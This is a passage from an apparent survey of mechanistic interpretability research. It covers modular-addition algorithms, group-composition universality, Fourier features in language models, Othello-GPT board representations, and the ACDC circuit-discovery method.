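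The measures can be computed only once the key frequencies are known, and Nanda and colleagues took those from the finished network. They also could not use the measures to predict when the jump would come. It remains unclear why training arrives at waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a network's ability to add with Fourier features does not mean that gradient-based training must find them, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) takes up the same question for two-layer networks.

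### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found a second algorithm, which they called the Pizza. They called the algorithm described above the Clock.

The Pizza appeared when they fixed the attention so that the network always gives a and b equal weight. Attention then cannot multiply anything and only averages the two embeddings. The average is the midpoint between two points on the circle:

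½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction is half the summed angle. All pairs with the same sum modulo 59 share a line, and the regions around these lines divide the disc like slices of a pizza. Since the factor cos(w(a − b)/2) can be negative, the midpoint can fall on either side of the centre. The MLP removes this ambiguity with absolute values, which its neurons can easily compute. The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t then turns half the summed angle into the full one. For each frequency, the score of c is

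|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's formula. The first makes the score depend on how far apart a and b are. If a and b lie opposite each other, their midpoint is at the centre and contains no information about the sum. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles that fail on different pairs. The network that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely got 32.8% of the pairs right with only one circle left in its embedding, and 91.4% with three.

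In that network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. In a network with ordinary attention, by contrast, the logit of the right answer depended little on the distance between a and b. When Zhong and colleagues blended fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions, networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp threshold. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to switch.

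Many networks did not clearly use either algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly passed the study's strict test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these for later study. Researchers who fully understood one network therefore could not reliably predict how another would solve the same task.

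Zhong and colleagues ran the Pizza's MLP on all inputs and showed that it doubles the angle, but they did not work out how its neurons do this. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes this step as numerical integration, in which the neurons respond to different angles and the sum of their outputs approximates an integral.

### From numbers to permutations

Universality is the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits for similar tasks. If it is false, findings about one small network may not carry over to others. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) tested the hypothesis on group composition, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which every element has an inverse. One example is S₅, the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining two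 reorderings means doing one after the other.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm for all finite groups. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every element g so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by tr(ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹)), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is highest when c = ab.

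For addition modulo 113, ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle w_k a, and the score is 2 cos(w_k(a + b − c)). The trigonometric algorithm is therefore a special case in which each key frequency is a different representation.

In a network trained on S₅, the group of reorderings of five items, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One records only whether a reordering takes an even or an odd number of swaps. The other, the standard representation, assigns each reordering a 4 × 4 matrix. Ablating the part of the MLP activations corresponding to ρ(ab), the standard representation's matrix for the product ab, raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55.

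Chughtai and colleagues then examined networks trained on seven groups and described the evidence for universality as mixed. All the networks seemed to use the same general algorithm, a finding they called weak universality. But runs that differed only in their random starting weights varied in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. This contradicts strong universality, the claim that similar training always produces the same features and circuits. The networks also did not simply learn the smallest representations that would work.

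#### Two explanations of the same network

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the same setup for S₅, but instead of matrix multiplication they found neurons that sort permutations into cosets, which are equally sized sets derived from a subgroup. For example, the permutations that move object 1 to position 5 form a coset.

One such neuron receives a number between −4 and 4 that depends on the first permutation, and another that depends on the second. The two numbers cancel exactly when the combined permutation belongs to the neuron's coset. An active neuron therefore rules out that coset. With five objects and five positions, 25 facts of this kind are enough to identify any permutation in S₅.

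The earlier tests could not easily distinguish between these explanations. Any function that depends only on where a permutation sends one object is a constant plus a component that belongs to the standard representation. A coset neuron will therefore look like part of the standard representation in a Fourier analysis, whether or not the network multiplies matrices. Good fits and successful ablations showed which information the network used, but they were consistent with more than one account of how it used that information.

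Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier studies had missed. The network learns a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute. This connects the representations of the first study with the discrete sets of the second.

Wu and colleagues also used a more demanding test. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, and calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. Checking every input would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so an explanation is useful in this test only if it makes the calculation faster. Their explanation made the calculation three times as fast, but guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for only 45% of the S₅ networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier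 explanations alone.

### One abstract algorithm

Two papers from 2025 argue that the differences between these networks matter less than they seem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares what the networks do to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that a number modulo 91 is determined by its remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10, because each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset and only one number belongs to both.

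A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use in this way. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduced approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. Each neuron is active for one such set of possible answers, and neurons with other frequencies rule out most of the set. In the example above, 17 and 25 are next to each other on the circle at k = 14 but almost opposite each other at k = 35.

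They also proved how many frequencies are enough. If m frequencies are chosen at random and

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

then, with probability at least ρ, the right answer modulo n outscores every other answer by more than δm. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies suffice. This is close to the three to five that Nanda and colleagues found. The required number grows only with the logarithm of n, and the number of frequencies in trained networks grew at about that rate too.

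The theory describes the first-layer neurons more simply than Nanda and colleagues did. The input to each neuron is approximately one wave in a plus one wave in b, with no product terms. When McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves of this kind, networks trained under many different conditions kept their full accuracy. Deeper layers of transformers did need product terms.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disputed the distinction between Clock and Pizza. They took two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one of each kind, and examined the inputs to all neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, the inputs for all pairs of numbers formed a filled disc, as expected for a Pizza, whereas in a true Clock they would lie on a circle. They also trained hundreds of new networks and found the same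 similarity between those with fixed attention and those with ordinary attention. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of network have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought. But they classified their networks mainly by outputs and gradients, and networks that form the same disc at an early stage can still differ in their outputs. The abstract algorithm also does not specify how a network carries out each step. It predicts that a new network will combine a few frequencies, but not which ones, so it is closer to weak universality than to strong. McCracken and colleagues only conjectured that it extends to all groups.

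The choice of mathematical tools can also hide a similarity between networks. Earlier studies of modular multiplication had found networks that seemed to use nearly all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that this was an artefact of using the Fourier transform for addition. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of a suitable base, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, they found that a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 used only a few frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar periodic features and the trigonometric identities in a diffusion model that adds numbers shown as images.

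### Addition in pretrained language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, in which sums do not wrap around at a prime. They nevertheless represent numbers partly as waves. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) examined how GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, represents the numbers from 0 to 99. A good description was a helix, a curve that circles round while it moves forward:

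h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), … ] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here h(a) is the model's internal vector for the number a, and C is a fitted matrix. The first entry increases with the number, and the others repeat with period T. These periods suit decimal notation because a wave with period 10 depends only on the last digit, and one with period 2 only on whether the number is even. In the small networks, by contrast, the frequencies varied between training runs. The study proposes that GPT-J combines the helices of two numbers as the Clock algorithm does.

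*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had already found such waves in the outputs of both attention layers and MLPs, and evidence that the model's answers depend on them. According to the paper, slow waves mainly give the approximate size of the sum, and fast waves give properties such as whether it is even. Anthropic described a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. For 36 + 59, one path through the model estimates the size of the sum and another uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ends in 5, which together give 95. The second path resembles a memorized table of digit sums more than a trigonometric identity.

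Nikankin and colleagues, whose "bag of heuristics" also covers GPT-J, rejected the idea that the model follows a single algorithm. The two explanations may conflict partly because they describe the same behavior in different terms. A neuron that responds to a wave of period 10 is most active for certain last digits, and one that responds to a slow wave is most active for a certain range of numbers. Either could look like a heuristic when examined alone. But the explanations imply different patterns of errors. A trigonometric algorithm should work about equally well for all numbers of similar size, while a collection of separate rules should fail where too few of them apply.

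A good helix fit doesn't prove that a model computes with the helix, because a model may represent numbers along a curve but use only part of it, as Hindupur and colleagues found for comparisons in Qwen. The account of modular addition has stronger support than any of these accounts of pretrained models. When Nanda and colleagues replaced most of the network with their formula, its performance improved.

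## Othello-GPT and its internal picture of the board

The account of modular addition covers the whole computation, from inputs to answer. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked a narrower question: whether a transformer that sees only lists of moves in the board game Othello forms an internal representation of the board. They found one and showed that it affects the model's predictions, but they did not explain which heads and MLPs work out the board, or how the model gets from the board to a legal move.

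### The game, the model and the training data

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour.

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers, eight attention heads per layer and about 25 million parameters, to predict the next move in a game of Othello. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4, or even that there is a board.

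Researchers trained one version of Othello-GPT on championship games, drawn from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. On new games, the championship version's top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the synthetic version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

Memorization cannot explain this. Li and colleagues trained another model on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. Most later studies use the synthetic version, and "Othello-GPT" below refers to that version unless stated otherwise.

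### Reading the board with probes

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the residual stream x after some number of moves, whether a given square is black, white or empty. They compared two kinds:

- A linear probe computes softmax(Wx), so the score for each of the three answers is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in x.
- A non-linear probe computes softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)). The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, which lets the probe combine pieces of information in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

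The table gives each probe's error rate in the layer where it did best.

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The non-linear probe recovered the board almost perfectly from the network trained on synthetic games, and Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was essentially non-linear.

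*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the study's probe was flexible enough that it may have computed the board itself rather than reading it from the model. The same kind of probe failed on the untrained network, which partly answers this concern. But a trained network might keep a tidier record of the moves, and the probe could then work out the board from that record. High probe accuracy also doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

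### Editing the board

Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations so that the probe reported a different board, and checked whether the predicted moves changed accordingly. To turn a white disc black, for example, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on a partial game up to a chosen layer. Starting at layer 4 worked best.
2. Adjust the residual stream at the last move by gradient descent until the probe reports a black disc on that square: x ← x − α ∂L/∂x, where L is the probe's loss for the desired board and α is the step size.
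3. Run the next layer. It partly restores the original board, because it also draws on activations that the edit did not touch. Adjust the residual stream again, and continue in this way to the last layer.
4. Take the model's N top predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and count how many are illegal and how many legal moves are missing.

On 1,000 positions that can occur in a game, the edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, with both sets of predictions scored against the edited boards. On 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The unreachable positions are the stronger evidence, because the model cannot have learned their legal moves from its training games.

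Li and colleagues then edited one square at a time and recorded how much each edit changed the probability of the top predicted move. In the synthetic version, the squares with a large effect were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship version, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect of a model trained on moves people chose for strategic reasons.

### "Mine" and "yours"

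The linear probe had failed because of its labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same model but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. The best linear probe accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% they listed for the non-linear probe.

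If a black disc on C4 stays unflipped for two turns, it is "mine" on Black's turn and then "yours" on White's. Its colour stays the same, but its role in the rules changes, because Black can use it to trap white discs and White can trap it.

| Player about to move | Disc on C4 | Label | m | t | m × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| White | Black | Yours | −1 | −1 | 1 |
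| Black | White | Yours | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| White | White | Mine | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the residual stream contains one number, m, for whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, and another, t, for whether that player is black or white. If each number is +1 or −1, the disc's colour is the product m × t. No weighted sum of m and t has the right sign for all four combinations, so a linear probe cannot read off the colour even though the two numbers determine it. A non-linear probe can combine them to recover the colour.

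This also explains the size of the original error. Whether a square is empty depends only on whether its token has occurred, which a linear probe can detect. About 47% of squares are occupied, and a probe that guesses their colour will get about half of them wrong, giving an overall error of about 23%.

These labels are useful because a single rule for legal moves in terms of "mine" and "yours" covers both players, whereas black and white would require two rules. Nanda and colleagues took this as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a model, because a failed probe may show only that the researcher chose the wrong categories.

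Other researchers have confirmed the linear representation. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, recreated the probes and used them to edit the model's internal board almost perfectly. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports 99.4% accuracy at layer 5 on 58,000 positions, and almost the same accuracy at the next two layers. These probes treat each combination of square and label as a separate direction, 192 in all. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) instead looks for structure that the directions share, on the grounds that squares and colours are distinct concepts.

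### Steering by vector addition

If the board is linear, editing it should require no gradient descent. Nanda and colleagues simply added a vector to the residual stream:

x′ = x + αv

Here v is the probe's direction for the desired label on one square, such as "mine" on C4, and α sets the strength. They used the same error measure as Li and colleagues, and also tried erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

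| Edit | Errors without editing | Gradient descent | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Vector addition worked at least as well as the more complicated method. This result also largely resolves the concern that a powerful probe might work out the board itself, since a linear probe has little capacity to do so and the directions it finds control the model's moves. The edit still had to be applied at several layers. Nanda and colleagues suggested that later layers may otherwise use leftover information about the original board or reverse the edit.

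### How the model fills in the board

The linear directions let Nanda and colleagues trace some of the computation. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about earlier moves to later positions in the sequence. Because a square stays occupied once someone plays there, this information is enough to identify the empty squares. A probe distinguished empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer's attention heads and 98.9% after them. Some heads attend only to earlier moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's.

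Working out who owns each disc is harder. A game can last 60 moves and the model has only eight layers, so it cannot update the board one move at a time as a person would. Nanda and colleagues also found a linear direction for discs that the latest move flipped. When they subtracted this direction for one flipped disc, the model's predictions better fit a board on which that disc had not been flipped, with 0.49 errors instead of 1.69. They did not work out how the model combines these changes over a whole game.

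They also found that the model does not always need the full board. From about move 30 onwards, it sometimes worked out the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the board, and more often towards the end of the game. By then few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a simpler rule may often be enough. Editing the model's internal board late in the game still changed its predictions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99. The model may therefore have more than one mechanism for finding legal moves, or it may make a rough guess in early layers and use the board to refine it later.

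Probes find only the properties that researchers think to test. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders, which need no labels, on a similar model. Features in the first layer often concerned corners and edges, and later ones concerned the central squares, where discs flip more often. Some features in layers 2 to 4 seemed to indicate discs that can never be flipped again. But these features varied between training runs of the autoencoder, and Du and colleagues acknowledged that the features might instead respond to simpler patterns at the edges and corners.

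### Smaller models, other model families and chess

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello models with one to eight layers. Even the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe on the first layer recovered the board state about as accurately in the small models as in the eight-layer model (90.8%).

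To test whether a model uses the board state that a probe can read from it, the researchers took a partial game and two possible next moves. They ran the model on the game with the second move, edited one layer so that the probe reported the board after the first move, and compared the resulting logits with those from an unedited run on the game with the first move. In the eight-layer model, the edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. A model with four layers and one head gave similar results. The edit did not work in the one-layer models, so their predictions did not depend on the board state even though the probe could read it.

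A plausible explanation for the negative result is that the rules require the model to combine information about several squares, and a one-layer model has no heads or MLPs after its only layer to do this. Edits also worked poorly in the last two layers of the eight-layer model, although the probes were near their most accurate there. An accurate probe, even a linear one, is therefore not enough to show that a model uses a representation.

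Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. When trained on the full set of synthetic games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When trained on only 20,000 games, the models had error rates between 24% and 42%. Error rates rose to between 3% and 6% when the models had to predict two consecutive moves, even with the full training set. Models pretrained on ordinary language often did worse than those trained from scratch.

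Yuan and Søgaard also tested whether different models learn similar representations. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's, then measured the cosine similarity between the mapped activations and the second model's, where 100% means the vectors point in the same direction. The scores ranged from 69% to 97%. Yuan and Søgaard considered this stronger evidence for an internal picture of the board than the earlier probes.

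That conclusion goes too far, because the similar activations could reflect the moves or the stage of the game as well as the board. The models compared were also trained on 20,000 games, and on synthetic data they still made illegal predictions more than a quarter of the time. The evidence that many architectures can learn the legal moves is solid, but the evidence that a model uses an internal board still comes mainly from the editing experiments on Othello-GPT.

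Studies of chess models provide some further support. Work by Toshniwal and colleagues on models trained on chess transcripts inspired the Othello study. Those models predicted legal moves accurately and seemed to track the board, but Toshniwal and colleagues did not look for an internal representation of it. According to *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a study of poker, later chess work found that linear probes recover the pieces and their squares, and that editing these features changes the predicted moves as expected.

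Unlike Othello-GPT, the chess engine Leela receives the board as input, so it does not need to reconstruct it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela represents good future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations.

### What people mean by "world model"

Much of the dispute over Othello-GPT comes from different uses of the term "world model". Li and colleagues meant an understandable model of the process that produces the training sequences, as opposed to "surface statistics", a long list of correlations. Hazineh and colleagues required only that the activations encode information about that process. Their one-layer model meets this standard, although it does not use the board it encodes. *Emergent World Beliefs* also requires that the internal state change roughly as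 the real one does and that the predictions depend on it.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that Othello-GPT learned an internal model of both the board and the rules. The evidence is much better for the board than for the rules, because the probes and edits do not show how the model gets from moves to the board or from the board to legal moves. It could apply something like the general rule of Othello to every line of squares, or have learned thousands of separate rules for particular squares.

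### A bag of heuristics

In July 2024, participants in the MATS programme posted *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on both steps. Their best guess was that the model has many independent local rules rather than a single compact algorithm, though they could not rule out that it also has one.

One neuron in layer 1 illustrates the first step, working out the board from the moves. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is usually right, since a move at A4 often traps the discs beside it. But the neuron also fires when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then have to correct the mistake. The rule applies only to these squares, not to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

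For the second step, the researchers listed 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty square followed by two opposing discs and one of the player's own. They looked for neurons that are active exactly when one of a set of patterns for the same move is present. They scored each neuron with F1, which is 1 for a neuron that makes no errors and lower for one that misses cases or gives false alarms. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 with a score above 0.99 covered 75.2% of the patterns.

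In layers 3 to 6, ablating such neurons lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average and barely changed the probabilities of other squares. In the last layer, it raised the probability of the corresponding move by 15%, so those neurons suppress legal moves. The researchers suggested that this suppression helps the model spread its probability evenly over legal moves, as random training games require.

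In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for rules more systematically. They fitted a decision tree to predict each neuron's activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. The trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. When the researchers replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees, the model still predicted legal moves accurately, but removing those neurons made its predictions much worse.

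They then ablated the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal, and compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with control positions where a different pattern did. Outside the central 4 × 4 squares, the move's probability fell to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the targeted pattern, compared with 0.8% of the control positions. The effect was specific to the targeted pattern, but in most positions the move kept much of its probability. Singh and colleagues concluded that they were missing other mechanisms. They also pointed to Maar's work on circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not consist of such rules.

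The local rules describe how the model computes its representation of the board, so they are consistent with the earlier probes and edits, which concern what the model represents. Many imperfect rules can together produce an accurate board, much as several neurons with partial rules can produce the right sum in arithmetic.

#### Are the rules an algorithm in disguise?

Several replies to the post questioned the contrast between heuristics and an algorithm. One commenter compared the model to a program that checks every square for legal moves. The program's source code is a short loop, but a processor that runs it performs a long series of local checks. If a parallel machine runs all the checks at once, they may look like unrelated rules. On this view, the distinction depends on whether a short description can generate all the checks.

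Another commenter argued that the architecture leaves the model few ways to compute the board. When the model computes the board at one move, it cannot use the finished boards from earlier moves, because these exist only in later layers, so it must use partly computed information, which may be unreliable. A transformer also has no loop over squares, so even a general rule would need a separate copy for each place on the board. In a further reply, a commenter found it plausible that Othello-GPT is already close to the best solution available to it.

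These replies show that finding many local neurons does not rule out an algorithm, but they do not establish that the model has one. Copies of a general rule should work equally well everywhere on the board, while independently learned rules should leave gaps and fail in unrelated ways. The post proposed checking whether the model's rare illegal predictions come from such gaps. Commenters also suggested training narrower networks or using more varied data to see whether a more regular solution appears.

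### Tests of coherence

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested models by their outputs alone and argued that a high rate of legal moves can be misleading. For example, in a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, a move is illegal only if its column is full. A model that ignores the game and always gives the seven columns equal probability would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

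They therefore compared whole continuations of a game:

- Compression: if two openings lead to the same board with the same player to move, the model should accept the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: if two openings lead to different boards, the model should recognize which continuations are legal after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these that it recognizes, and precision is the share of the differences it makes that are correct.

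A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. In a separate test, Vafa and colleagues let the models play but replaced some of their moves with random legal ones. The last column gives the share of games that stayed legal when they did this 10% of the time.

| Othello model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games with detours |
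|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The well-known version of Othello-GPT, trained on synthetic games, passes every test in this study. Reports that cite the study as evidence against Othello-GPT's internal board leave this out. The version trained on championship games is the one that fails, and the original probes were also much less accurate on it. It was trained on far fewer games, and those games contained few of the strange moves that random play produces, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of less data from the effect of less varied data.

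The compression score is also a harsh test of the championship version. A model scores zero for a board if it accepts even one sampled continuation after one opening but rejects it after the other. A model trained on strategic play gives many legal moves a probability near the 1% threshold, so small differences can move them across it. But the games with detours do not depend on this threshold and point to the same weakness.

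Results for street maps show more directly that an accurate probe does not guarantee a coherent internal map. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on random routes through Manhattan. A linear probe identified the current intersection 99% of the time, but the model's compression precision was only 0.50.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, an overlapping team (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models rely on the board when they learn something new. They assigned each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a model further on a small sample, and recorded its answers for other games. They repeated this with many sets of labels. A model that generalizes from the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board, and its answers for different boards should often differ. On scales where 1 is perfect, their pretrained transformer scored 0.70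 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer without any Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

The model was more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal moves. In a related experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained models to output the full board. When a model produced the wrong board, that board often had the same legal moves as the true one. They concluded that the models recover enough of the board to find the next moves but do not use the board itself as a basis for new tasks.

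This is a fair objection to the idea that predicting moves gives a model a general understanding of the game, but it is weaker evidence about the representation inside Othello-GPT. Vafa and colleagues trained their own models, whose top predictions were legal about 90% of the time, far less often than the original's. Random labels are also a demanding test, because two boards that differ by one disc can have opposite labels, and a model that represents both accurately may still treat them as similar. The editing experiments show that Othello-GPT uses its internal board to choose legal moves, but do not test whether it can use the board for anything else.

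*MetaOthello* (2026) extends the Othello-GPT setting by training transformers of the same size on variants of Othello, both separately and mixed together. This makes it possible to study how one network represents games that share a board but differ in their rules.

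## Automating the search for circuits

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges between its heads and MLPs, too many for the IOI and greater-than teams to have tested each one by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the pruning step of the usual workflow with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). Researchers still choose the task and interpret the result.

### The ACDC algorithm

ACDC needs the model's computational graph G, a set of prompts that bring out the behaviour, a corrupted counterpart for each prompt, and a threshold τ. It then works as follows:

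1. Start with a subgraph H that contains every edge of G.
2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last.
3. Take the next node v and go through its incoming edges, starting with those from the latest layers.
4. Remove one of these edges, w → v, for a trial. Node v now receives the output that w had on the corrupted prompt.
5. Compare the predictions with those of the full model. If the removal raises the KL divergence by less than τ, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise put it back.
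6. After the last node, return H.

The KL divergence measures how far the subgraph's probabilities Q are from the full model's probabilities P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ_t P(t) ln(P(t) / Q(t))

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and ACDC averages it over the prompts.

An invented model with five edges illustrates this. It has an input, a head A, a later head B and an output. The input is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Head A copies the input, and head B outputs 0.9 times A's output plus 0.1 times the input. Only two answers are possible, and the logit difference between them is 2.7 times B's output plus 0.3 times A's. On the original prompt, both heads output 1, so the logit difference is 3 and the right answer has a probability of 95.3%. In this example, τ is 0.05.

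| Edge tested | Logit difference without it | Rise in KL divergence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0.30 | 0.378 | Keep |
| A → output | 2.70 | 0.002 | Remove |
| A → B | 0.27 | 0.387 | Keep |
| Input → B | 2.43 | 0.007 | Remove |
| Input → A | 0 | 0.494 | Keep |

ACDC returns the chain input → A → B → output, which has a logit difference of 2.43. With τ set to 0.001, it would have kept all five edges.

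ACDC's decision about each edge depends on its earlier decisions, which causes trouble when two components can replace each other. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer whose MLP responds if either of two heads is active. ACDC removed the first head's edge because the second head made up for it, and then had to keep the second. It therefore found only one of the two heads in the true circuit. Backup heads like those in the IOI circuit could cause the same error.

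### Rival methods and first results

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods, which they adapted to the same task. Subnetwork probing (SP) gives every component a mask value between 0 and 1. It adjusts these values by gradient descent, rewarding accurate predictions and few active components, then rounds each value to 0 or 1. Head importance score for pruning (HISP) uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters and keeps the k highest-scoring ones. Both methods select whole components, while ACDC selects edges.

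In its best-known result, on the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the circuit researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. But Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction of that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of it. This run used the task's own metric, the probability difference, instead of the KL divergence.

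On IOI, one run found nine heads, all among the 26 in the published circuit. The run took only eight minutes on a single graphics processor because the researchers had not split the heads into query, key and value inputs. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours.

On the docstring task, ACDC found a circuit with fewer edges and a higher logit difference than the manual one. A run that used the logit difference kept 98 of the small model's 1,377 edges and reached a mean logit difference of 0.32, compared with −0.62 for the eight manually identified heads and their 464 edges. ACDC also showed where head 1.0 connects, which the original researchers had not worked out. But it could not show that head 1.4 has two functions, because the graph did not distinguish between token positions.

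Another group used ACDC on a behaviour with no known circuit, the choice of "he" or "she" after text such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't". The result pointed to an MLP in layer 7 at the word "is", where researchers would have had little reason to look.

### Published circuits as the answer key

To score the methods, Conmy and colleagues treated the published circuits as correct. At each threshold, they calculated the share of the published circuit's edges that the method found and the share of all other edges that it wrongly included. Plotting the first share against the second gives a ROC curve. The area under it (AUC) is 1 for a method that separates the two groups of edges perfectly and about 0.5 for guessing.

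With KL divergence and corrupted prompts, ACDC had the highest AUC on all three language tasks, but it led SP by only about 0.05. Other settings gave very different results. The table shows ACDC's AUC when it replaced missing edges with activations from corrupted prompts or with zeros.

| Task | Corrupted, KL | Corrupted, task metric | Zeros, KL | Zeros, task metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
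| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Compiled: share of x's | – | 0.68 | – | 1.00 |
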